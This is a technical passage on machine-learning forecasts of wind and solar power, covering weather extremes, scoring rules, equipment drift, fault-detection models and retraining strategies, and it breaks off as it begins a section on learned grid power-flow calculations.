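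The power in wind grows with the cube of its speed, so a 9 m/s wind carries 42 per cent more power than an 8 m/s wind, although it is only 12.5 per cent faster. A forecast of 14 m/s when the wind is 18 m/s does no harm, because turbines typically run at full output at both speeds. Near the shutdown speed, an error of 2 m/s can miss the loss of a farm's entire output. The turbines on a farm meet slightly different winds and don't all stop at once, and some newer designs reduce their output gradually. But a large storm can push many farms past their shutdown speed within a few hours.

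Cold causes a smaller error. Air at −15 °C is about 12 per cent denser than air at 15 °C, so a turbine running below its maximum output produces about 12 per cent more power at the same wind speed. A power model with no temperature input cannot account for the increase.

The curve also makes it risky to average the wind before converting it to power. Suppose tomorrow's wind has an even chance of being 20 or 28 m/s. The curve gives 300 MW for the average speed of 24 m/s, but the farm will produce either 300 MW or nothing, an average of 150 MW. At lower speeds, averaging first can underestimate output instead. An even chance of 6 or 10 m/s averages to 8 m/s, for which the curve gives 89 MW, but the average output is 106 MW. A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by converting each possible wind speed to power before averaging.

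Some wind power forecasts combine a weather model with a power curve. *WindFM* (2025) attributes their limited accuracy to the weather models' coarse grids and sensitivity to starting conditions. Weather can also change the power curve.

### Ice, snow, dust and cloud

When ice coats turbine blades or snow covers solar panels, the power forecast is wrong even if the forecast of wind or sunlight is perfect. If the power model has no input that reveals the ice or snow, this is a temporary form of concept drift that ends when it melts.

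Ice distorts the shape of a turbine's blades, so the turbine captures less power from the same wind, and the added weight and vibration can cause its control system to shut it down. Ice shut down many turbines in Texas during Winter Storm Uri. On the hypothetical farm, a wind of 10 m/s should produce 174 MW. If ice stops 40 of the turbines and reduces the output of the other 60 by a fifth, the farm produces 83 MW, less than half the forecast.

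Training data can hide the effect of icing on wind power. *Graph Neural Networks in Wind Power Forecasting* uses a measure of output that excludes the effect of unavailable turbines, so its models learn what the wind would have produced with every turbine working. This is sensible for repairs, which have nothing to do with the weather. But if a farm's log lists iced turbines as unavailable, the correction also removes the losses from icing, and the model learns to predict normal output in freezing fog.

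Snow on solar panels causes the largest forecast errors on the day after a storm, when the sky may be clear and the irradiance forecast high. A power model then predicts high output from panels that are producing almost nothing. Using recent output as an input helps only while the snow lasts. Dehghan and colleagues compare their models with a simple method called smart persistence, which scales the previous day's output by the next day's expected sunlight. For example, snow-covered panels might produce 5 MW on a day when clean ones would have produced 50 MW. If the snow slides off at dawn the next day and the sunlight is the same, smart persistence forecasts 5 MW but the panels produce 50 MW. The method also fails on the first day of snow, when its forecast is based on output from clean panels.

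Dust and smoke in the air block sunlight. Many weather models assume a seasonal average amount of both, so their irradiance forecasts are too high on smoky days. EPRI identifies lower solar output as the largest effect of wildfire smoke on the power system, and notes that smoke can affect areas hundreds of miles downwind. If smoke blocks 30 per cent of the light, a solar plant's output falls from a forecast 80 MW to about 56 MW. Some of the dust also settles on the panels and reduces output, even under clear skies, until rain or cleaning removes it.

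Fast cloud changes cause errors that don't show up in hourly averages. Under broken cloud, a 100 MW solar plant might swing between 90 and 30 MW several times in an hour. A forecast of 60 MW can match the average for the hour while being 30 MW off at nearly every minute, and batteries or fast generators have to cover the difference. Across a whole region the swings partly cancel, because clouds reach different plants at different times. A weather front that arrives an hour earlier than forecast is harder to absorb, because it darkens neighbouring plants at almost the same time.

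Ordinary trials may not reveal any of these failures. In an EPRI trial, nine commercial companies forecast the output of four solar sites in the south-eastern United States for three months, and their accuracy varied widely. Three months is long enough to find a bad supplier, but the sites may well have had no snow, smoke or dust in that time.

### AI weather models on record-breaking days

Until recently, almost every wind and solar forecast depended on a weather model that solves the equations of atmospheric physics. Machine-learning models now compete with these models in predicting the weather. GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi were all trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system,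 IFS. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026), AIFS produces forecasts ten times faster than IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy. EPRI advises system operators to consider preparing their software for such models, which could supply more frequent forecasts.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests weather models in unprecedented conditions, when grid operators need them most. For each calendar month and each quarter-degree grid cell, the paper finds the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the AI models were trained. It counts any later value beyond those limits as a record. In 2020, land areas outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.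 One heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

The AI models were compared with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Most of them had smaller errors than HRES over all of 2020, but in record-breaking weather HRES beat every AI model at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for 2018, and again when they compared the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES on a common set of record-breaking events.

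The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if a soft limit lay near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly the same whatever the margin, and it had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that AI models interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas the physical equations in HRES still apply in conditions that nobody has recorded. They also found that the AI models tended to be wrong about the same events, so averaging several of them protects an operator less than it would if their errors were independent.

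*Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) compares AIFS with IFS on storms Éowyn and Amy, which struck north-western Europe in January and October 2025. AIFS predicted the tracks and general structure of both storms well but underestimated their peak winds. As Éowyn crossed Ireland, AIFS forecast weakening winds near the storm's centre, but the actual winds stayed strong. The true shortfall may be larger than measured, because the wind knocked out a weather station on the Scottish island of Tiree during Amy. When the wind is near a wind farm's shutdown speed, underestimating the peak leads to a forecast of full output for the hours when the turbines stop.

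### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues' main test scored each model only on the occasions when a record occurred. This rewards exaggeration, a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicts a record every day will do well on the record days, and the score leaves out all the other days. Zhang and colleagues were aware of this and also ran tests that count false alarms, and one that selects events by what the models forecast. HRES still performed better.

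Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined how far the ranking depends on the score. The Zhang here also led the earlier study. The score that looks only at extreme outcomes is the outcome-weighted mean squared error:

$$\text{owMSE} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,(x_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i r_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the forecast, $y_i$ is the outcome, and $r_i$ is 1 if the outcome broke the record and 0 if it did not. The alternative is the threshold-weighted mean squared error (twMSE), which averages the following quantity over all days:

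$$s_t(x,y) = (y-t)_+^2 - (x-t)_+^2 - 2\,(y-x)\,(x-t)_+$$

Here $t$ is the old record, and $(z)_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. A lower score is better. Days when both the forecast and the outcome stay below the record add nothing to the score, and missed records and false alarms both raise it.

Suppose the highest wind speed recorded so far at a site is 20 m/s, and ten days look identical the evening before. The wind reaches 16 m/s on nine of them and 24 m/s on the tenth. One forecaster predicts the average, 16.8 m/s, every day. An alarmist predicts 24 m/s every day.

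| | Ordinary mean squared error | Outcome-weighted | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16.8 m/s | 5.8 | 51.8 | 1.6 |
| Always 24 m/s | 57.6 | 0 | 43.2 |

Neither forecaster can tell the stormy day from the others, yet the outcome-weighted score gives the alarmist a perfect result. The threshold-weighted score reverses the ranking, but it penalises false alarms three times as much as misses of the same size. The penalty is 48 for forecasting 24 m/s on a 16 m/s day and 16 for forecasting 16 m/s on a 24 m/s day. The score also favours forecasts of the average, which an AI model learns to produce when trained to minimise squared error.

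Biegert and colleagues applied both scores to forecasts for 2022 from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, between one and ten days ahead. HRES was generally best on the outcome-weighted score for heat, cold and wind records. On the threshold-weighted score at longer lead times it was considerably worse than every AI model, and Aurora was generally best. The reason is visible in how often each model predicted a record. Their published rates convert into the following counts for every 100 records that occurred:

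| | Heat: caught | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Wind: caught | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 | 38 | 62 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 91 | 19 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 | 4 | 96 | 14 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 | 10 | 90 | 5 |

HRES catches almost four times as many wind records as Aurora but raises about eleven times as many false alarms. On these counts, HRES is the better choice for wind if a missed record costs more than about twice as much as a false alarm; otherwise Aurora is better. For heat, the break-even cost ratio is about 3.3. At large wind farms, a missed storm shutdown could easily cost more than twice as much as a false alarm, because the operator loses power that the schedule relied on, while a false alarm means paying for idle reserve. However, records are only a rough guide to shutdowns, because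 the record at a sheltered inland site may be 14 m/s, at which a turbine runs normally.

Biegert and colleagues also separated how much information each forecast contained from its calibration, or how well its numbers matched reality. The four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and most of the difference in scores came from poor calibration. This is encouraging for power forecasting because a power model trained on past weather forecasts and actual output already corrects some miscalibration. If the AI wind forecast is regularly 3 m/s too low in storms, the power model can learn to expect more wind. However, it needs enough storms in its training data, and record-breaking winds are by definition missing from that data.

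### Comparing whole ensembles

In the example, a model that minimises squared error should forecast 16.8 m/s, even though the wind is never 16.8 m/s. HRES instead produces one physically possible course of the weather, which may hit an extreme, overshoot it or miss it. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing the two mistakes a difference in the type of forecast for a difference in quality.

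An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same moment, each a possible outcome, and the share of members that exceed a threshold gives the probability of exceeding it. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against the IFS ensemble on land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also tested a version of the IFS ensemble corrected with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a formula that adjusts the ensemble's average and spread according to its past errors.

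In forecasts of record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext2 improved on the raw IFS ensemble by 24 per cent, WeatherGen by 21 per cent and EMOS by 14 per cent. These figures use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). The score covers all days, so exaggerating the chance of a record does not improve it.

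Wessel and colleagues also counted the records that were hotter than every ensemble member's forecast. The raw IFS ensemble missed 39 to 45 per cent of records, depending on lead time. WeatherNext2 missed 9 to 17 per cent, WeatherGen 11 to 21 per cent and EMOS 9 to 16 per cent. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above every IFS member even in the forecast from 12 hours before.

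On this count, EMOS closes the gap with the AI models. But the count considers only days when a record was broken, so it can reward forecasts that exaggerate the chance of a record, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. EMOS does exaggerate: records occurred only 0.72 times as often as its probabilities implied. The ratio was 1.48 for the raw IFS ensemble, which predicted too few records, and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the AI ensembles. The AI models therefore achieved their low miss rates with probabilities close to correct.

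The result is less secure than it appears because it depends on which data are treated as the truth. ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast, contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main results. When they switched to ERA5, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the AI models, but by less. The AI ensembles missed 50 to 52 per cent of station records entirely, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the IFS ensemble.

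Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, in a single year, and they note that it varies smoothly across space and time. The strongest winds in a storm can occupy a narrow band, which a coarse grid blurs. The temperature results therefore weaken the claim that AI models cannot handle record-breaking weather in general, but they do little to weaken Zhang and colleagues' finding on wind.

### From AI weather forecasts to megawatts

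AI does less well in ensemble comparisons for wind. Kocsis and Baran tested the IFS and AIFS ensembles against wind measurements at 9,246 stations in the autumn of 2025. The raw IFS ensemble was better at every lead time, by about 4 per cent on a score for the whole range of forecast probabilities. Kocsis and Baran suggest that its finer grid, 9 km against about 30 km, partly explains this. A statistical correction for each station removed most of the gap, and the IFS's remaining advantage was clear mainly in the first few days. The correction mattered more than the choice of model, because without it both ensembles did worse than a simple forecast made from each station's latest 50 observations. The measurements were mostly of ordinary winds, 10 metres above the ground.

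*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. The researchers converted single forecasts of temperature, wind, pressure and rain into probabilities, and found that two machine-learning models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings. They fitted and tested the conversion on the same data, so the result measures how informative the forecasts could be after an ideal correction. They also used grid cells of 1.5 degrees, over 150 km from north to south, which smooth out the local wind peaks that stop turbines.

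For wind at hub height, the choice of reference data again affects which model appears to forecast best. Lee, Alessandrini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of AI Weather Predictions and Traditional Numerical Weather Predictions*, found that a physics-based American model with a 3 km grid gave the best forecasts of wind at 10 metres over the first 48 hours, while AIFS showed too little variation. AIFS did best at 100 metres, but the reference there was ERA5, on which AIFS was trained. They caution that measurements at that height are hard to find.

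AIFS also produces values only every six hours. If the wind at a farm is 22 m/s at noon, 27 m/s at three o'clock and 22 m/s at six, a forecast with values only at noon and six shows full output all afternoon, although the turbines stop for part of it because the wind is too strong. *ML-based time interpolation of AIFS Ensemble for renewable energy forecasting* (Brenna Schjønberg, Parviero and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI model to fill in the hours between and feeds the result into models of renewable output, with the IFS ensemble for comparison. Such a model can learn how wind usually changes between two values, but the values at noon and six may contain no sign of a short peak.

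The six-hour step is a greater obstacle for solar power, which rises and falls within a day. For this reason, Lee and colleagues judge AIFS irradiance not yet suitable for solar forecasting. Clouds add a version of the averaging problem. If a plant is equally likely to produce 90 MW under a clear sky or 20 MW under thick cloud, a forecast of 55 MW minimises the expected squared error but is 35 MW wrong either way. Solcast (2025), a company that sells solar forecasts, compared AIFS with two physics-based models at most of the world's capitals, one, three and five days ahead. According to pv magazine's *Accuracy Analysis*, the average error of AIFS was good, but it predicted too little sunlight overall and too few days that were fully clear or heavily overcast.

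AI models built to forecast sunlight may do better. *SolarSeer* (2025) describes a model that forecasts irradiance across the United States for the next 24 hours on a 5 km grid. Its RMSE was 27 per cent lower than that of the same 3 km American model when both were compared with a reconstruction of past weather, and 15 per cent lower when they were compared with readings from 1,800 measuring stations. Both figures are averages over all conditions, and they cover only sunlight, not the effects of snow or dust on the panels.

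Few studies have tested AI weather forecasts against measured power output. *Application of data-driven weather models in short-term wind power forecasting* (Canaydin, 2025) used Pangu-Weather and wind output data from the Belgian grid operator, and reports more accurate and more timely power forecasts. Its published summary gives no figures and does not report results for storms separately. *Forecasting extremes* (Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, 2026), from ECMWF, describes the skill of AI models on extreme events as an open question, and the planned comparison includes wind speed but not power. A direct test would run several years of AI and physics-based ensemble forecasts through the same power model, then add up what misses and false alarms would have cost an operator across all days, including those without storms.

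## What happens when the equipment changes but the model does not?

The relationship a model learns from a plant's past output holds only while the plant stays the same. Panels gather dust, technicians recalibrate sensors and households add solar roofs, so the same sunshine or wind later produces a different reading. This is called concept drift, and it can last for years without any unusual weather to alert the operator.

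### Slow and sudden changes

Some equipment changes so slowly that the effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary forecast error. Solar panels commonly lose around half a per cent of their output each year, so after five years a model that hasn't been updated forecasts about 2.5 per cent too much. Rain, hail and sand roughen the front edges of turbine blades, so the turbine captures a smaller share of the wind's power. Batteries lose capacity as they age. Suppose a battery that once stored 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) now holds 90. If it starts full and delivers 45 MWh, half its charge is left, but a model that assumes the original capacity gives 55 per cent.

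Dirt reduces solar panels' output faster than ageing does. In a dusty dry season, panels can lose 0.2 per cent of their output per day, so two months without rain can reduce output about as much as twenty years of ageing. One good rainstorm then restores most of the lost output, so a model retrained just before the rain will forecast too little output just after it.

Other equipment changes are sudden. If a faulty wind vane leaves a turbine facing 10 degrees away from the wind (a yaw error), simple theory predicts about 4.5 per cent less power at moderate wind speeds. New inverter software might limit a 100 MW solar farm to 70 MW. A model trained before the update would stay accurate on dull days but forecast up to 30 MW too much at a sunny noon. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) lists soiling and inverter replacement among the changes to watch for, along with updates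 to the weather model, which can alter a forecast's inputs while the plant stays the same.

Sensors can also change while the machine does not. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Vestas wind turbines, calculated how each turbine's performance had drifted from year to year. Most of the drifts were positive, as if the turbines improved with age. The study attributes this to Vestas periodically recalibrating the measuring system, which lowered the wind speed recorded for the same output. One turbine's performance declined markedly, and its blade-load sensors showed no sign of recalibration, which suggests that the loss was real.

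Such changes are common even in young machines. *Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring* (Letzgus, 2020) examined 600 signals, mostly temperatures, from 33 turbines in their first five years of service. SCADA is the system that collects a turbine's sensor readings. Over more than two years, one third of the signals had at least one change point, a moment when the signal's usual behaviour shifts. More than half of the gearbox signals did. Some outdoor thermometers had drifted severely.

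### Why solar forecasts fall behind growing capacity

New panels change the relationship between weather and output faster than ageing does. *Foundation-Style Pretraining for Scalable and Transferable Distributed PV Forecasting* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that China added 153 GW of distributed solar, meaning small systems on roofs and similar sites, in 2025 and ended the year with 530 GW. A model trained on the national output from these systems at the end of 2024 and never updated would forecast 29 per cent too little a year later in the same weather.

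Multiplying the old forecast by the growth in capacity works for a single plant, where output at time *t* is the capacity $c_t$ times a fixed function of the weather. It can fail badly for a city, because people add panels in some districts faster than in others. Suppose panels yield 80 per cent of capacity under clear skies and 20 per cent under cloud. The north of a city has 80 MW of panels and the south has 20 MW, and then the south grows to 80 MW. Total capacity rises from 100 to 160 MW, so the operator multiplies the old model's forecast by 1.6.

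| Weather | Actual output after growth | Old forecast × 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| North clear, south cloudy | 80 MW | 109 MW |
| North cloudy, south clear | 80 MW | 51 MW |
| Both half clear (50 per cent) | 80 MW | 80 MW |

The scaled forecast is right only when both districts have the same weather. The old model learned to weight northern weather four times as heavily as southern weather, and multiplying its total does not change that ratio.

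Geng and Gu (2025), in *SolarBoost*, describe a method from the Chinese company Alibaba that estimates capacity cell by cell. It divides a city into $K$ small areas and forecasts the total output as

$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_{t,i}\, f(x_{t,i})$$

where $x_{t,i}$ is the weather forecast for cell *i*, $f$ is the output of one unit of capacity in that weather, and $c_{t,i}$ is the cell's capacity. The function $f$ is the same everywhere. Differences between cells in panel type, angle and efficiency go into $c_{t,i}$, so it also absorbs gradual ageing.

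Nobody measures output or capacity in each cell, so SolarBoost uses only the city's total output, its total installed capacity from monthly official figures, and the weather. It starts from equal capacities and alternates between two steps. With the capacities fixed, it adds a small decision tree to $f$ that reduces the remaining error. With $f$ fixed, it re-estimates the capacities with a Kalman filter, the method that adjusted the French demand model's multipliers, and penalises sudden jumps. After many rounds, both $f$ and the capacities settle.

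Separating capacity from weather also keeps data useful for longer. There were far fewer solar panels in 2020 than in 2024, but output on a sunny day in either year is evidence of how much one unit of capacity produces in the sun. Alibaba's engineers can therefore retrain the model every week on all the data since January 2020.

Geng and Gu tested SolarBoost on five cities in eastern China. In City A, its RMSE was 14 per cent lower than that of a model using the city's average weather and 17 per cent lower than that of a model using every cell's weather with fixed sensitivities. In the other four cities, it improved on these models by 3 to 10 per cent. The test covered only September 2024, so it did not include snow or winter sun.

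The advantage was far larger on artificial data, with errors 18 to 46 per cent as large as the competing models'. The inputs in that data varied independently from cell to cell, as in the first two rows of the table above. Neighbouring parts of a real city usually share most of their weather, so they are closer to the third row, where simple scaling works.

SolarBoost has run since October 2024 in a province with 37 GW of distributed solar, where operators previously made the forecasts by hand. The developers define accuracy as one minus the RMSE and report a rise from 95.7 to 96.3 per cent, so the error fell from 4.3 to 3.7 per cent, a reduction of about 14 per cent. They also credit the forecasts with letting the grid use 63.89 million kilowatt-hours of solar power over 90 days, worth $0.41 million, that would otherwise have been wasted. These are the company's own figures, and the comparison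 is with earlier practice rather than a parallel trial.

### Detecting faults from expected temperatures

Equipment changes cause a different problem for fault detection, where the model is meant to detect those changes. A gearbox bearing runs hotter under heavy load and in warm weather, so a fixed temperature limit has to be above the highest normal temperature. A bearing that is 10 °C too hot on a cold day with little wind may stay well below that limit.

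A normal-behaviour model avoids this by predicting the temperature of a healthy machine. Engineers train it on records from when the machine was healthy, with load, speed and air temperature as inputs and bearing temperature as the output. In service, they subtract the prediction from each reading to get the residual, which should stay near zero. If the model predicts 61 °C and the sensor reads 63 °C for an hour, the difference may be noise, but a gap of 6 °C that lasts for days raises an alarm. The method needs no examples of failure, and Letzgus cites cases in which such models found faults months before a costly breakdown.

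The model assumes that the healthy machine does not change, but maintenance can change it. In one of Letzgus's examples, technicians replaced a cooling fluid and the bearing ran noticeably hotter from then on. After such a job, the residuals rise and may trigger the alarm even though nothing is wrong.

The opposite error, a missed fault, is more dangerous. Tveten and Stakkeland (2024), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, studied large electric motors on ships, which engineers monitor in the same way. In one motor, the residuals fell by about 7 °C and stayed there after maintenance that changed the cooling. Suppose the alarm level is 8 °C. Before the change, a fault that adds 10 °C sets off the alarm. Afterwards, the same fault brings the residual to only 3 °C, and the motor has to overheat by 15 °C to set off the alarm. Tveten and Stakkeland call this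 "blinding".

### How retraining can hide a fault

Regular retraining would remove both errors, but it can also remove the signal of a developing fault. For example, if wear raises a bearing's temperature by 1 °C a month above the healthy level, and the alarm is set at 5 °C above that level, a model trained once, before the wear began, triggers the alarm after five months.

Suppose engineers retrain the model every month on the latest three months of data. Each new version's "normal" temperature then includes the average wear over those three months. Its predictions are 1.5 °C below the true temperature just after retraining and 2.5 °C below it just before the next retraining. The residual never reaches 5 °C, so the bearing can wear until it fails without an alarm. With a twelve-month window, more of the training data comes from the healthy period, and the alarm sounds after about six and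 a half months.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when the first training set already contains a fault. Letzgus therefore proposes searching old records for change points before training, by comparing the statistical pattern on either side of each candidate date. The method correctly classified more than 90 per cent of the 600 signals as having a change point or not. It could also automatically remove the most severe 60 per cent of change points, with fewer than 4 in 100 detections wrong.

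Deciding which changes a model should learn as normal takes some knowledge of the machine. Letzgus notes that gradual changes almost always come from faults, while abrupt ones may come from either a fault or a technician's work. A failing component rarely runs cooler, so a fall in temperature is usually safe to treat as normal. For oil pressure, a rise is usually the safe change. A maintenance log would settle many cases, but Letzgus reports that analysts seldom have complete information about repairs.

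### A drift detector step by step

One of the oldest drift detectors, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, dates from the 1950s. It keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest residual and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary noise, usually half the size of the shift to be detected. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Small or negative residuals lower $S_t$ toward zero, and repeated larger ones raise it.

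In the series below, a bearing's residuals average zero for six days and then 2 °C for six days. The allowance $k$ is 1 °C.

| Day | Residual (°C) | Residual minus 1 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | −0.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
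| 10 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

With a threshold of 1, the detector raises a false alarm on day 4. A threshold of 2 avoids the false alarm and detects the change on day 8, the second day of the change. A threshold of 4 delays detection until day 10, and a threshold of 5 until day 12.

Standard theory gives the trade-off over longer periods if the noise is independent from day to day and follows a bell curve. The figures below assume a shift of one standard deviation of the noise, with thresholds measured in standard deviations and $k$ set to half a standard deviation.

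| Threshold | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | about 336 | 8.4 |
| 5 | about 930 | 10.4 |

Each step up in the threshold adds two days of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. At one false alarm per signal every two and a half years, an operator with Letzgus's 600 signals would get about two every three days. Real temperature residuals also tend to stay high or low for days at a time, which makes false alarms more frequent. *CARE to Compare* (2024), a public dataset of wind-turbine records, includes a score that rewards both early detection and few false alarms, because a detector can easily do well on one alone.

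A CUSUM alarm shows only that the average residual has changed. The usual response for a power forecast is to retrain the model, but for a gearbox the change may be the fault the model is meant to detect.

Tveten and Stakkeland distinguish drift from overheating by how long the change lasts. Their version of CUSUM multiplies the average residual since a possible change by the square root of the number of readings, so 2 °C over 100 readings scores 20 and 7 °C over 9 readings scores 21. It considers only changes that began long enough ago to be drift, which lasts more than a day, whereas overheating in these motors develops within hours. When it detects drift, it shifts all later residuals by a constant so that they centre on zero again, without retraining the model. In tests on data from 45 motors with simulated overheating, this improved detection after sudden shifts. The rule would not work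 for a worn gearbox, because that fault also lasts for months.

### Retraining on recent data

For forecasts, where hiding a fault is less of a concern, the simplest remedy is to retrain regularly on a moving window, such as the latest 90 days. Suppose a plant loses 10 per cent of its output overnight. After 30 days, a third of the window reflects the change, so the retrained model has corrected roughly a third of the error, and it needs the full 90 days to correct the rest. A 30-day window would adapt three times as fast, but a model trained only on June data would have no examples of snow or low winter sun.

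One way around this is to learn the shape of the relationship from the long record and use recent data to adjust a single number, such as SolarBoost's capacity or the ship motors' offset. This suits changes that scale or shift everything equally, but not the 70 MW inverter limit, which changes the output only in strong sun.

Retraining a model on a fixed schedule can work better than waiting for a detector to signal a change. *When to Retrain* (2026) tested scheduled retraining against ADWIN, a detector that compares average errors in two windows, on artificial data streams. After abrupt changes, scheduled retraining gave 70.3 per cent correct predictions and ADWIN 61.4 per cent. Under gradual change, the figures were 71.2 and 55.2 per cent. When old conditions kept returning, ADWIN was slightly ahead, at 57.8 against 56.0 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. This last case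 is the closest to solar panels that repeatedly get dirty and are cleaned by rain. Scheduled retraining also did better on records of loans and network traffic, but none of these tests used grid data.

Retraining achieves little when nothing important has changed. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) tested weekly and monthly retraining of models that predict prices in Germany's market for reserve power. Revenue barely changed, and some models did worse. The test period was only a seventh of the data, so each retraining added few new examples. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) notes that when a model is retrained on its full history, the training set grows whenever new records arrive. A moving window keeps the set the same size.

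### Borrowing from similar sites

A new plant has no data to retrain on, and a plant with new inverters has only a short record that is still valid. Transfer learning starts from a model trained elsewhere and adjusts it with the little local data available.

Abdullah and Faruk (2026), in *Transfer Learning with Conformalized Quantile Regression for Solar PV Forecasting*, trained a network on about seventeen years of hourly data from Alice Springs in the Australian desert, then adjusted it for a 10 kW rooftop system in Bangladesh. With one month of local data, the transferred model had an RMSE of 0.503 kW. A model trained on the local data alone had an RMSE of 0.659 kW, slightly worse than repeating the previous day's output. With three months, the gap narrowed, with an RMSE of 0.421 kW for the transferred model and 0.488 kW for the local one.

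After three months, the transferred model's 90 per cent prediction intervals contained 94.3 per cent of the actual values over the whole day, against 84.2 per cent for the local model's. Between 7 and 9 in the morning, however, they contained only 70 to 80 per cent, while the local model's contained 87 to 90 per cent. Abdullah and Faruk suspect that the network had learned how quickly the sun rises at Alice Springs, Australia. The Bangladeshi system was simulated and the test covered a single December, so a real rooftop system with dirt and shade might benefit less from the transfer.

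Chen and colleagues went further and used no local training. They trained one model on 340 solar stations in Ningbo, China, and tested it on 139 others in a later period. They report that it beat models built for individual stations at horizons from six hours to seven days. The model isn't given a station's name or location, so it must estimate the station's size from its recent output. In principle, that lets it adjust to new or dirty panels without retraining. But all 479 stations are in one city, so the test stations had much the same climate as the training stations.

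The loss of accuracy is easier to see across more varied sites. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* compared day-ahead forecast errors at sites included in training with errors at unseen ones. Even for the best solar models, average error, scaled to the size of the site, was about 1 percentage point higher at unseen sites. For wind models, it was typically 0.7 to 2.0 points higher, since hills and valleys shape the wind differently at each farm. The increase was smallest for demand forecasts.

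### Adapting without the original data

Sometimes the owner of the original training data will not share it, and the new site has no usable meter readings. *FreeGNN* (Bahi, Ourici and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case. It keeps two copies of a trained model, a "student" and a "teacher". The method trains the student to match the teacher's forecasts on slightly altered inputs, and the teacher is a slow-moving average of past versions of the student. The method also stores a small set of earlier inputs to keep the student from forgetting old conditions, and it makes stronger updates when the inputs shift more.

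The results only weakly support the idea. On data from seven wind farms, FreeGNN's average error was 5.237, compared with 5.301 for the best competing model, STGCN, but FreeGNN's RMSE was worse. On two solar plants, STGCN was better on all four measures. The solar record covers only 34 days and the third dataset comes from a single turbine, so they are weak evidence for claims about unseen sites. The paper's tables also give average errors for the same wind data that differ by a factor of more than thirty, and the paper does not explain the change in scale.

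Weather data alone cannot reveal blade wear, because wear does not change the weather. Better experiments would not remove this limit. The teacher model keeps forecasting the old output, and the student model learns to match those forecasts. Adaptation without measured output can help with covariate shift, but correcting for ageing equipment requires some data on the plant's recent production.

Continual adaptation can also go wrong when the equipment has not changed, because each update builds on the last and errors can accumulate. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) reports that forecasts on weather data diverged when a model kept adapting. To limit this kind of error, other researchers periodically reset such models to an earlier version. If the plant has changed, however, a reset also removes the useful adaptation and brings back the old errors.

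## How do learned grid calculations behave after an outage or a load surge?

When a line trips, flows change across the grid at once, and the operator needs new calculations straight away. Power flow calculates the voltages and line flows for known loads and generator settings, while optimal power flow (OPF) chooses the settings. At full accuracy, both are slow enough to limit what an operator can check. One standard test network has 9,241 buses and 16,049 lines and transformers, so almost 129 million pairs of these lines and transformers could fail together. At 10 milliseconds per power flow, checking every pair would take 15 days.

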